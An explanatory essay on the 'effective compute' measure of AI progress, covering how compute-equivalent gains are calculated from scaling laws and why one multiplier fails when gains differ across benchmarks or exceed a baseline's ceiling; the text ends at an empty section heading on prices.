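# Why one effective-compute number cannot express every gain in AI capability

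## Effective compute and how it is calculated

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence by expressing improvements in methods as multiples of computation. If a new technique lets a developer get the same result with a tenth of the training computation, it counts as a tenfold increase in compute, even though the developer has bought no extra chips. Researchers apply the measure mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to learn how much of the models' improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger machines.

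### Compute, loss and benchmarks

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Post-training follows, and can include fine-tuning on a much smaller set of chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for answers that people or an automatic check approve.

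Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For pre-training a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

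Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift from scaling up pre-training to scaling up inference, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains to techniques that use more computation on intermediate steps before the final answer. The usual definition of effective compute counts only training, so a technique can score very well on this measure even if it makes every answer require far more computation.

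Researchers can compare models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, the score is the share of problems answered correctly. For raw language modelling, the usual score is loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the actual next tokens in a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

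### From a score to a multiple of compute

Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Given an amount of compute, the curve yields a loss. One can also read it the other way, starting from a loss and finding the compute needed to reach it, and this second reading is what the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) relies on. The calculation has four steps:

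1. Fit a curve to the scores of the older method, the baseline, at several amounts of training compute. The baseline runs should be compute-optimal, meaning that no cheaper run of the same kind would have reached the same score.
2. Train a model with the new method, using a known amount of compute $C$, and score it on the same measure.
3. Find the compute $C'$ at which the baseline curve reaches that score.
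4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Suppose a new method achieves the same score with $10^{24}$ FLOP as the baseline does with $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its gain is $10^{25}/10^{24}$, or 10x. More generally, if the baseline scores $P = f(C)$ with compute $C$, a new method that scores $P_{\text{new}}$ with compute $C_{\text{new}}$ has a gain of $f^{-1}(P_{\text{new}})/C_{\text{new}}$.

A real curve shows how delicate the inversion is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write out the inverse of a widely used scaling law, the "Chinchilla" law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

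$$C(L) = \frac{5.4 \times 10^{19}}{(L - 1.69)^{6.5}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty in the text itself that no model can remove. On this curve a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP ends at a loss of about 1.910 and a run of $10^{25}$ at about 1.845. A new method that reached 1.845 with only $10^{24}$ FLOP would have a gain of 10x. The same improvement in perplexity, from about 6.8 to about 6.3, looks trivial, which is part of the reason for translating it into compute. But the steep exponent also magnifies measurement errors, and a loss measured 0.01 too low would turn the 10x into 15x.

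Often there are too few published models to fit a curve. Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, mostly settled for lower bounds on the gain. They looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, so the gain is more than 20x, though the estimate is somewhat noisy because the two models also differ in design and training data.

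With slightly more data, one can assume that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, training a checking model on every step of a solution instead of only the final answer raised a mathematics score by about 8 percentage points, while using 200 times more training compute raised it by 20. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that the technique was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

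The straight line is a strong assumption. Google researchers fine-tuned their language model PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 540-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark. Comparing the two models directly gives a gain of more than 67x, while the straight-line fit gives 1,700x. Davidson and colleagues found some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high.

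A poor baseline also inflates the result. The first estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages a model to write out its reasoning step by step, was more than 9x on many benchmarks. It came from PaLM models, some of which Google had trained on too little text for their size. A second estimate, with a different family of models, was mostly between 1.2x and 2x. Part of the drop is probably because the second set of tasks was less mathematical.

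### Where to take the reading

Even with good curves, researchers have to choose a performance level at which to compare them. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the size of the measured gain depends on the target. Better algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because early methods can reach it with modestly more compute, but they seem to explain almost everything if the target is hard.

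Gundlach and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of small transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above it. The gap grows with scale because loss above the irreducible level falls faster with compute for transformers (as $C^{-0.093}$) than for LSTMs (as $C^{-0.067}$). Gundlach and colleagues therefore distinguish the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) function from a CEG multiplier, which other writers tend to merge. The function $f(C)$ gives the gain at every scale, so that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. A multiplier, the figure people usually quote, is the value of that function at one chosen $C$.

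The size of an effective-compute gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that one can ask how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one, or how much less the new method needs to match the old, and that discussions often conflate the two. The rounded coefficients in Gundlach and colleagues' paper give a rough estimate of both at a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOP. A transformer could match an LSTM trained on that budget with about a fourteenth of the compute. An LSTM would need about 37 times the budget to match a transformer trained on it, assuming that the fitted curve holds a little beyond the actual runs. Both figures are valid measures of how much better the transformer is.

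Finally, the measured gain depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers.

### From the gain to effective compute

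Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods used. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, using methods that give a 10x gain, has an effective compute of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The unit is operations of the baseline method, so two figures are comparable only if they share a baseline. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a better method in its newsletter as shifting the whole curve of capability against training compute to the left by the size of the gain.

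Real models combine many improvements, and in practice multiplying the individual gains overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and replaced four of its components with older versions, first one at a time and then all together. Multiplying the individual results predicted that the four modern components would give a combined gain of 3.55x, but the measured gain was 1.33x. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicted 21.7x, but they measured 7.9x. They suspect that an old component performs worse in an otherwise modern model than it did alongside its original components, which would make each modern component look more important than it was.

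### Why people want one number

One reason to calculate effective compute is to compare techniques whose results are measured on different scales. It is not obvious whether a gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics benchmark is worth more than a 10% fall in perplexity. Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain as a "common currency" for such comparisons, and used it to survey methods ranging from web browsing to better prompts. They listed costs separately. For example, having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and pick the best improved results on a mathematics benchmark by as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

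A second use is to separate better methods from more hardware. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 2012 to 2023 with about 231 published models, which they scored by perplexity on standard text collections. Nobody had retrained the old models at modern scale, so they fitted one equation to all of them:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

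$E$ is the irreducible loss, which the main fits omit because the data didn't allow a precise estimate of it. $N_{\text{eff}}$ and $D_{\text{eff}}$ are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. The growth of those factors represents progress in methods. In the preferred fit, this progress doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). When the fit is extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, better methods contribute a factor of about 22,000 and physical compute a factor of about a million, so effective compute grows roughly 22-billion-fold.

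Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a gain of 22,000x in their data. Gundlach and colleagues later calculated a total from experiments and published estimates instead, and got 3,360x for roughly the same period. Their figure is an extrapolation from very small models, and changing the difference between the two slopes by up to a quarter gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. I trust neither total to better than an order of magnitude.

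Forecasters need to know how fast effective compute grows. One researcher, giving a personal view in Epoch AI's newsletter, guesses that the training compute required for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a result that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP now would take $10^{23}$ in three years, which would weaken any hope that only a few companies will be able to afford it. Such a decline could also help explain how the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute.

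Policy is another reason to measure effective compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) deals with compute thresholds for the EU AI Act. A threshold set in raw FLOP corresponds to a more capable model every year that methods improve, while one set in effective compute would, in principle, keep corresponding to the same level of capability.

All of these uses treat the gain as a property of the method, or effective compute as a property of the model, but each calculation uses only one measure of performance. Ho and colleagues' factor of 22,000 is for predicting text, and Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction in compute is for classifying images. When OpenAI published the image result, it wrote that it was unclear how far such trends would carry over to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that a 5x gain on one benchmark in their own figures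 does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute. Extra compute tends to improve many skills together, while a technique may improve only one, as learning to use a calculator improves arithmetic. If a method is worth 3x on one benchmark and 30x on another, and the baseline would never catch up on a third at any scale, it is unclear what it means to say that the method is worth "10x".

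## When one number suffices and the two ways it fails

A single multiple has a clear meaning if a new method changes a model's scores exactly as extra training compute would have changed them. Write $f_k(C)$ for the score that the baseline reaches on skill $k$ with training compute $C$. The new method is worth one number, $m$, if its score on every skill is

$$P_k(C) = f_k(m \times C)$$

with the same $m$ for all skills and with every $f_k$ increasing. The curves can have quite different shapes for arithmetic, translation and law, and only the multiplier has to be common to them. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis, such a method shifts every skill's curve to the left by the same distance.

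### What follows from a common multiplier

If the condition holds, the compute-equivalent gain is $m$ on every skill. The gain on skill $k$ is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the compute at which $f_k(C') = f_k(m \times C)$. Because $f_k$ is increasing, no two amounts of compute give the same score, so $C' = m \times C$ and the gain is $m$.

It also follows that any two models rank the same way on every skill, because each model has one effective compute, $m \times C$, and the model with more of it scores higher on everything. If the ranking reverses on even one skill, the condition fails. Thomas Larsen argues against using effective compute in a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In his hypothetical example, developers might build systems that are better than today's at reasoning but worse at retrieving knowledge. A single effective-compute number could not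 rank such a system above today's systems on reasoning and below them on retrieval.

Reversed rankings would also reveal any method whose gains differ between skills, if researchers could train baseline models with any amount of compute. Suppose a method is equivalent to 3x more training compute on one skill and 30x more on another. A baseline model with ten times the training compute of a model that uses the method would do better on the first skill and worse on the second. The same reversal would occur with any baseline model that has between 3 and 30 times the new model's training compute.

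Unequal gains in benchmark points, on the other hand, do not show that one number is insufficient. Suppose that a method is worth exactly 10x compute on two benchmarks whose curves both flatten out at 80%, and that the baseline scores 40% on one and 78% on the other. With S-shaped curves of ordinary steepness, the method could raise the 40% to about 70% and the 78% to just under 80%. Ten times the compute would have produced the same scores, even though the point gains alone suggest that the method helps one skill and barely affects the other.

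The requirement that the curves increase also matters in practice. On a multiple-choice test with four options, small models all score about 25% by guessing. The curve is flat there, so the same score corresponds to a wide range of compute and we can't read off a gain.

The multiplier may also change with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. If the multiplier at each scale is the same for every skill, each model still has a single effective compute, but the method no longer has a single multiplier.

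### How much noise and variation the condition can bear

No real set of scores will satisfy the condition exactly, partly because of luck. A model that would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly will typically score within about 3.5 percentage points of that on a 200-question test. The gap between two such models is uncertain by about 5 points, so it has to reach roughly 10 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. With 2,000 questions, a gap of 3 points would be enough. A reversed ranking counts as evidence only if the lead on one skill and the deficit on the other are both that large. Reversals found by searching for them still call for some caution, because twenty models form 190 pairs, and a few pairs will swap places on some benchmark by chance.

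Small differences between skills, even real ones, are harmless for most purposes. If a method is worth 8x on one skill and 12x on another, calling it 10x is wrong by at most a quarter, and the new model is better on one skill but worse on the other only against baseline models with 8 to 12 times its compute. At the tenfold yearly improvement guessed in Epoch AI's newsletter, the difference between 8x and 12x is about two months of progress, which hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, while the difference between 3x and 30x is a full year.

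So the tolerable spread depends on the comparison. Suppose the method's gains on all relevant skills lie between $m_{\text{low}}$ and $m_{\text{high}}$. On every skill, the new model then beats baseline models with less than $m_{\text{low}}$ times its compute and loses to those with more than $m_{\text{high}}$ times its compute. A single number between the two is good enough for comparing models many orders of magnitude apart in compute, but it can mislead badly about two models released in the same year.

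### Finite multipliers that differ

When the multipliers are finite but the difference between them is too large to ignore, the model has a separate effective compute for each skill. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP by the method worth 3x on one skill and 30x on the other has an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{24}$ on the first and $3 \times 10^{25}$ on the second. Neither the geometric mean of the two gains (9.5x) nor the arithmetic mean (16.5x) predicts the score on either skill.

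Larsen mentions a case in which one of the gains is no gain at all. People often calculate effective compute from perplexity, but chain of thought does not improve perplexity, although it does improve performance on tasks. The gain is 1x by one measure and well above 1x by the other. (The text on which researchers measure perplexity is fixed in advance, with no room for the model to work anything out on the side.)

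This failure is inconvenient, but the number for each skill is still meaningful. Some amount of baseline compute would match the new method on that skill, and one could in principle train a baseline model with that much compute to check. A list of gains, one for each skill, would keep the information that the single number loses.

### Targets above the baseline's ceiling

The calculation fails more completely when the baseline's curve levels off below the new method's score, because the equation $f_k(C') = P_{\text{new}}$ then has no solution. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in their formal definition of the gain. They note that if an algorithm's performance plateaus, the gain may be undefined at some performance levels, and that people say informally that the old algorithm would need "infinite" compute.

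Benchmark scores are prone to the problem because they have a maximum and so cannot follow a straight line for long. Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores of earlier models. A sigmoid has a ceiling, and the estimate depends heavily on where one puts it.

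Suppose that the baseline's score follows

$$f(C) = \frac{0.8}{1 + e^{-2(\log_{10} C - 25)}}$$

so that it scores 0.40 with $10^{25}$ FLOP and approaches 0.80 as compute grows without limit. A new method, also trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, achieves some higher score $P$. Solving $f(C') = P$ and dividing by $10^{25}$ gives the gain:

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{P}{0.8 - P}}$$

At a score of 0.60, the fraction is $0.60/0.20 = 3$ and the gain is about 3.5x. As $P$ approaches 0.80, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the gain grows without limit. At 0.80 and above, the formula gives no value for the gain.

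Now suppose that the true ceiling is 1.0. Keep the same steepness and make the curve pass through the same starting point, 0.40 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, which moves its midpoint to about $10^{25.2}$. The gains come out very differently:

| Score of the new method | Gain if the baseline's ceiling is 0.80 | Gain if the baseline's ceiling is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.5x | 2.5x |
| 0.70 | 9.4x | 4.2x |
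| 0.79 | 153x | 7.3x |
| 0.80 | none | 7.9x |
| 0.85 | none | 12x |

A researcher would struggle to choose between these two curves from baseline data alone. Below $10^{25}$ FLOP they never differ by more than two percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of a 200-question test over most of the range where the score is worth measuring. They separate clearly only in larger runs, such as at $10^{26}$ FLOP, where one curve is at 0.70 and the other at 0.83. Without such a run, the claim that no amount of compute would bring the baseline to 0.85 rests on an assumption about the ceiling. Under a different, equally well-supported assumption, the same result is a 12x gain.

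Even a finite gain means little close to a ceiling. On the curve that levels off at 0.80, a score of 0.7999 corresponds to a gain of about 31,000x, roughly 200 times the gain at 0.79, though the score is only about one percentage point higher. Larsen makes this objection using LSTMs. If their performance on some benchmark flattened out, switching to transformers could register as a millionfold increase in effective compute at very large scale, even if the two models differed little in what they could do. The multiple alone doesn't show whether a huge gain came from a breakthrough or from a curve that had gone flat.

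Loss has the same weakness at the low end of its range, since it approaches the irreducible loss as a floor. That floor is 1.69 in the Chinchilla law, but Gundlach and colleagues mention that other researchers later analyzed the same data and estimated it at 1.8. If a new model reached a loss of 1.75 on that text, the Chinchilla formula, with its floor of 1.69, would give an equivalent of about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If the floor were 1.8, no transformer of that kind could reach 1.75 at any size, and neither could any other model, since the floor is supposed to represent the unpredictability of the text itself. The sensible conclusion would be that the estimate of 1.8 is too high.

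### Three ways of never reaching a score

People who say an older method would "never" reach some result may mean one of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

A mathematical proof can show that no network of a certain kind can perform a task, whatever its size. Circuit complexity, the study of what can be computed in a limited number of parallel steps, provides such proofs for transformers that must answer without intermediate text, and counting arguments about memory provide them for fixed-state models. If a new method can perform the task, its effective-compute gain over that kind of network is unbounded, with two reservations. The proofs typically concern inputs of unlimited length, while a benchmark's inputs have a maximum length, and a big enough network may handle all of those. Some of the proofs also rest on conjectures that nearly all specialists believe but nobody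 has proved.

**The target may lie above a fitted ceiling.** A curve fitted to a series of runs, including reinforcement-learning runs, may level off below the target. The claim that the target is out of reach is then statistical, and only as good as the fit. It is credible when the runs extend well into the flat part of the curve and the scores there have stopped rising. The ceiling is a guess when the curve is still climbing at the last data point, as in the example above.

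The baseline's curve may reach the target, but only at an amount of compute that the available data or hardware can't support. Epoch AI remarks that when a gain is very large, the pre-training run it implies could be "a purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text to train a frontier model many orders of magnitude larger than, say, xAI's Grok 4. A developer could generate synthetic text to fill the gap, but Epoch AI expects that this would substantially change how performance scales with compute. The curve used to calculate the gain would then no longer apply.

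A common rule for compute-optimal training is to use 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a baseline run of $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, the equivalent of the 153x gain, would take about 70 trillion tokens. A millionfold gain over $10^{25}$ FLOP would correspond to a run of $10^{31}$ FLOP, which would need nearly 6,000 trillion tokens and a model of almost 300 trillion parameters.

A limit of this kind can change over time. A run that was out of reach in 2020 may be routine now, whereas a proof holds permanently and a fitted ceiling holds until someone trains a larger model. Unless there is a proof, "more than 100x, the largest baseline run available" is more informative than "infinite", because the lower bound remains true even if the baseline later catches up.

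### Old-paradigm and new-paradigm units

A commenter raised the question of infinite gains in a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a post by Tom Davidson, who also led the 2023 survey that introduced the compute-equivalent gain. The post simulates what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research and kept improving algorithms while the supply of chips stayed constant. The simulation represents capability as one quantity. It assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI by as much as it has in recent years, and it counts a tenfold increase as one year of progress at the recent rate.

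On that scale, thirty years of progress in one year would take efficiency gains of thirty orders of magnitude. The alternative in the post, which Davidson considers more likely, is a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute".

The commenter found this confusing because any gain in capabilities raises effective compute by definition. Effective compute is estimated as the amount of compute the old paradigm would have needed for the same performance. The commenter suggested that the intended answer might be "infinity", meaning that no amount of compute in the old paradigm would match the new one.

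Davidson replied that the answer depends on which paradigm supplies the unit. He imagined a new paradigm in which one doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. The shift could bring more than ten orders of magnitude of growth measured in old-paradigm compute, but the same progress might look like only a couple of orders of magnitude within the new paradigm. A 1,000-fold increase is three orders of magnitude and a doubling is about 0.3, so one order of magnitude in new units corresponds to about ten in old ones, which is consistent with his estimates.

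This resolves the apparent contradiction. The commenter is right about the usual definition, since effective compute does rise enormously when measured in old-paradigm units. Both figures in Davidson's example are finite, rather than infinite as suggested, because he assumes that enough old-paradigm compute would always produce the same capability.

If the old paradigm has a ceiling, the two units are no longer interchangeable. Suppose the baseline levels off at 0.80, and a new method, whose curve is equally steep but has a ceiling of 1.0, scores 0.85 with $10^{25}$ FLOP. No amount of baseline compute can match that score, but baseline compute can still be converted into new-paradigm compute. The new method needs about $8.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to match the baseline's 0.40, a saving of about 12x, and $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ to reach 0.80, which the baseline only approaches. Every possible baseline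 model therefore has an effective compute below $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ in new-paradigm units. Increasing the baseline's compute a hundredfold, from $10^{26}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP, less than doubles its effective compute.

One could avoid undefined gains by always measuring in units of the newest method, but then the history has to be recalculated after each such change, and the figures depend on a method nobody had at the time. The new units also fail if the new method has a ceiling of its own, for example on factual recall, that the old method exceeds. Each method then has scores that the other cannot match, so neither can serve as the unit for both.

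### Whether a large enough baseline would match anything

One objection is that the ceiling problem doesn't exist, because a large enough baseline model would match any result. Every gain would then be finite, though some would be very large.

For predicting text, there is decent evidence in favour of this view. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the irreducible loss separately for LSTMs, for transformers with the components of 2017 and for modern transformers, and got a value close to 1.9 each time. If all three have the same irreducible loss, an LSTM will eventually reach any loss that a transformer reaches. A rough calculation from their rounded coefficients suggests that an LSTM would require about $5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP to match a transformer trained with $10^{25}$, or 50,000 times as much. This estimate has no value as a forecast, because it extrapolates more than twelve orders of magnitude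 beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would also require more than a thousand trillion tokens, so the LSTM catches up only in the sense that Epoch AI calls fictional.

The view is also trivially correct for any fixed benchmark. A test is a finite list of questions, so some sufficiently large network could store all the answers. But the baseline's training wouldn't necessarily produce that network. More compute makes a model better at what its training rewards, which is predicting the next token of ordinary text. A skill that contributes almost nothing to that objective may improve very slowly with scale or stop improving.

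Where a proof rules out greater size as a remedy, the view is wrong as stated. Its defenders can answer that in practice developers would change the rest of the method too. They would let the large model write out its reasoning, give it better data, or train it for longer on worked examples. That is true, but those additions change the baseline. The compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with an old one whose architecture, data, training objective and way of answering stay the same while its compute grows. If the old method can adopt any technique it lacks, it can match any new method, and the resulting multiple no longer measures the value of the adopted technique.

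## How far measured gains differ between benchmarks

A single multiple is a reasonable summary of a method whose gains range from 8x to 12x across skills, but not of one whose gains range from 1x to 100x. Researchers have estimated how widely gains vary from the data they had: published results for individual techniques, pairs of models with and without reasoning training, yearly trends in training compute, and the prices of running benchmarks.

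### Techniques added after pre-training

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of enhancement to a model that has already been through pre-training. Developers can teach the model to use tools, give it better prompts, build a program around it that splits up a task and keeps notes (scaffolding), generate many answers and pick one, or fine-tune the model on better data. Most of the gains are lower bounds, but some of the original papers reported several benchmarks, so one can see how far the gain from a single technique varies:

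| Technique | Benchmarks with a large gain | Gain | Benchmarks with a small gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (using tools) | Factual knowledge, mathematics, questions about dates | more than 20x | Translation | none |
| RETRO (looking up similar text in a database) | Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles) | more than 43x | Curation Corpus, LAMBADA (both text prediction) | almost none |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | more than 26x | PhysicalQA, CoQA (question answering) | about 2x |
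| Minerva (fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers) | MATH, OCWCourses (hard technical problems) | more than 67x | GSM8K, MMLU-STEM (easier ones) | less than 9x |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human examples and ratings) | TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests | more than 130x | Many other language benchmarks | none |

Each row compares the same technique on mostly the same models, so the contrast is hard to attribute to differences between model families. Some of the contrasts make sense. RETRO retrieves stored passages that resemble the text it is predicting, so it presumably helps most when a benchmark resembles its database. On C4, a collection of ordinary web text, its gain was 8x for one model and 17x for another. Toolformer's result is more surprising, because its translation did not improve even though it had access to a translation system.

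Comparing one row with another is riskier, because the figures of 43x, 67x and 130x are each just the size of the largest model in the comparison divided by the size of the smallest. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, which gives a lower bound of about 130x. If OpenAI had also trained a much larger GPT-3, that bound might have been higher. The table therefore doesn't show that InstructGPT's training was a stronger technique than few-shot prompting.

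The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem, because inventors of a technique mostly tested it where they expected it to help. They used mathematics to test a model trained to check mathematical solutions (more than 26x), programming problems to test a method of selecting computer programs (about 6x), and question answering to test a version of GPT-3 with a web browser (about 13x). Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may pick benchmarks that flatter their method, and are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it comes out well. Both habits inflate the typical gain. They also hide some of the variation between benchmarks, because researchers are less likely to report a benchmark where the technique made no difference.

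One of the highest figures in the survey, more than 3,900x for InstructGPT at following instructions, deserves little weight. It is the product of two gains, 30x from human examples and 130x from human ratings, and the experiments with transformer components showed that multiplying gains tends to overstate the total. The score also measured how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is almost exactly what reinforcement learning had trained the model to increase.

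The table omits scaffolding because Davidson and colleagues gave no multiple for most of it. A plain language model can't run code, browse or store memories, so they had no baseline to compare against.

### Reasoning models

A better test would try one technique on benchmarks that its inventors did not choose. Epoch AI came closer to this in 2025 with the first generation of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

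Epoch AI paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built on: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 with GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each model family and benchmark, it fitted a sigmoid to scores against pre-training compute and used the curve to convert the reasoning model's score into a gain. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and Mock AIME (practice papers for an American mathematics competition). The reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models.

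The gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond was roughly 9x. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 64,000-token thinking budget showed the clearest difference between benchmarks, gaining four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

Sampling error could produce a fourfold difference between the gains in effective compute measured on two benchmarks. Suppose each benchmark had 200 questions and a tenfold increase in compute raised scores on each by 15 percentage points. The gap between two models would then be uncertain by about 5 points on each benchmark, and the difference between the two gaps by about 7. A fourfold difference in gains corresponds to 9 points, only slightly more than that uncertainty, and any error in the fitted curves would add to it. Epoch AI often runs a benchmark 8 or 16 times, which averages out random variation in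 the model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

The two mathematics benchmarks give another reason for doubt. The gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH for OpenAI's models, but larger on MATH for Anthropic's. If the figures measured how much reasoning training helps with each kind of mathematics, we would expect the larger gain to be on the same benchmark in both families.

There is better evidence that reasoning models gain almost nothing on some tasks. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark for which it had pairs. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others showed an improvement of more than 5 percentage points. Over time, reasoning models pulled far ahead of the trend for ordinary models on Mock AIME, but barely pulled ahead on GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph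 was taken, or on Lech Mazur's test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

Epoch AI suggests that mathematics gained more because a program can check the answers, which gives training a clear signal, and because AI companies had worked hard on it. GeoBench may also depend on how well a model interprets images. These explanations don't fit the results on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, where o1 and other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model with a reputation for good writing and probably more training compute. The 10% may also be too low an estimate for tasks in general, since benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best.

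This wider comparison measures gains in percentage points rather than compute, so "no improvement" means a gain of 1x only if extra training compute would have raised the score. If the ordinary models' scores didn't rise with compute either, the benchmark can't be used to estimate the size of the gain.

Part of the gain Epoch AI measured came from longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of longer thinking from that of other improvements. Each contributed roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so if the total were 10x, each would contribute about 3x. The separation is imperfect because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking increased its output by another factor of 10 to 20.

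*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested newer models on seven difficult benchmarks and found that the value of longer thinking also depends on the task. Performance improved with inference compute on all seven. Raising the budget above the size developers usually report brought substantial further gains on research mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and cyber-attack tasks, but much smaller ones on health advice and software engineering. A table of gains by skill would therefore look different at 1,000 tokens per answer than at 100,000.

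Epoch AI considers its estimates highly uncertain for other reasons too. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, in which case some of the gain would come from the better starting model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training. There was too little data to fit a curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families.

### Yearly rates of progress

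Estimates of annual gains in training efficiency vary even more, but mostly for reasons other than differences between skills. Epoch AI's literature review found values from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including error bars. Most of the studies it reviewed rate each model by a single measure of capability, so they provide little evidence on whether mathematics progressed faster than, say, translation.

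The method alone can greatly change the measured gain. A 2025 paper by Anson Ho and others estimates a gain of 6x a year with its main method, 20x with a different statistical fit, and about 10x when it directly tracks the fall in compute needed for a given capability. The direct estimates range from 2x to 400x.

Direct tracking is easy to understand, but its estimates are easily distorted. The researcher picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fits a line to them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this in 2025 at a series of levels and found that the compute required fell by a median of 16x a year. At one level, however, the line implied about 30,000x a year. Epoch AI explains how two models can produce a similarly implausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly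 and had used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. The gap more likely reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies than a month of algorithmic progress.

Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, also raises the apparent rate. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the teacher, although the small model depends on it. If developers distil some skills more than others, the measured gains will differ between those skills for a reason unrelated to better algorithms.

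### Prices by task and by score

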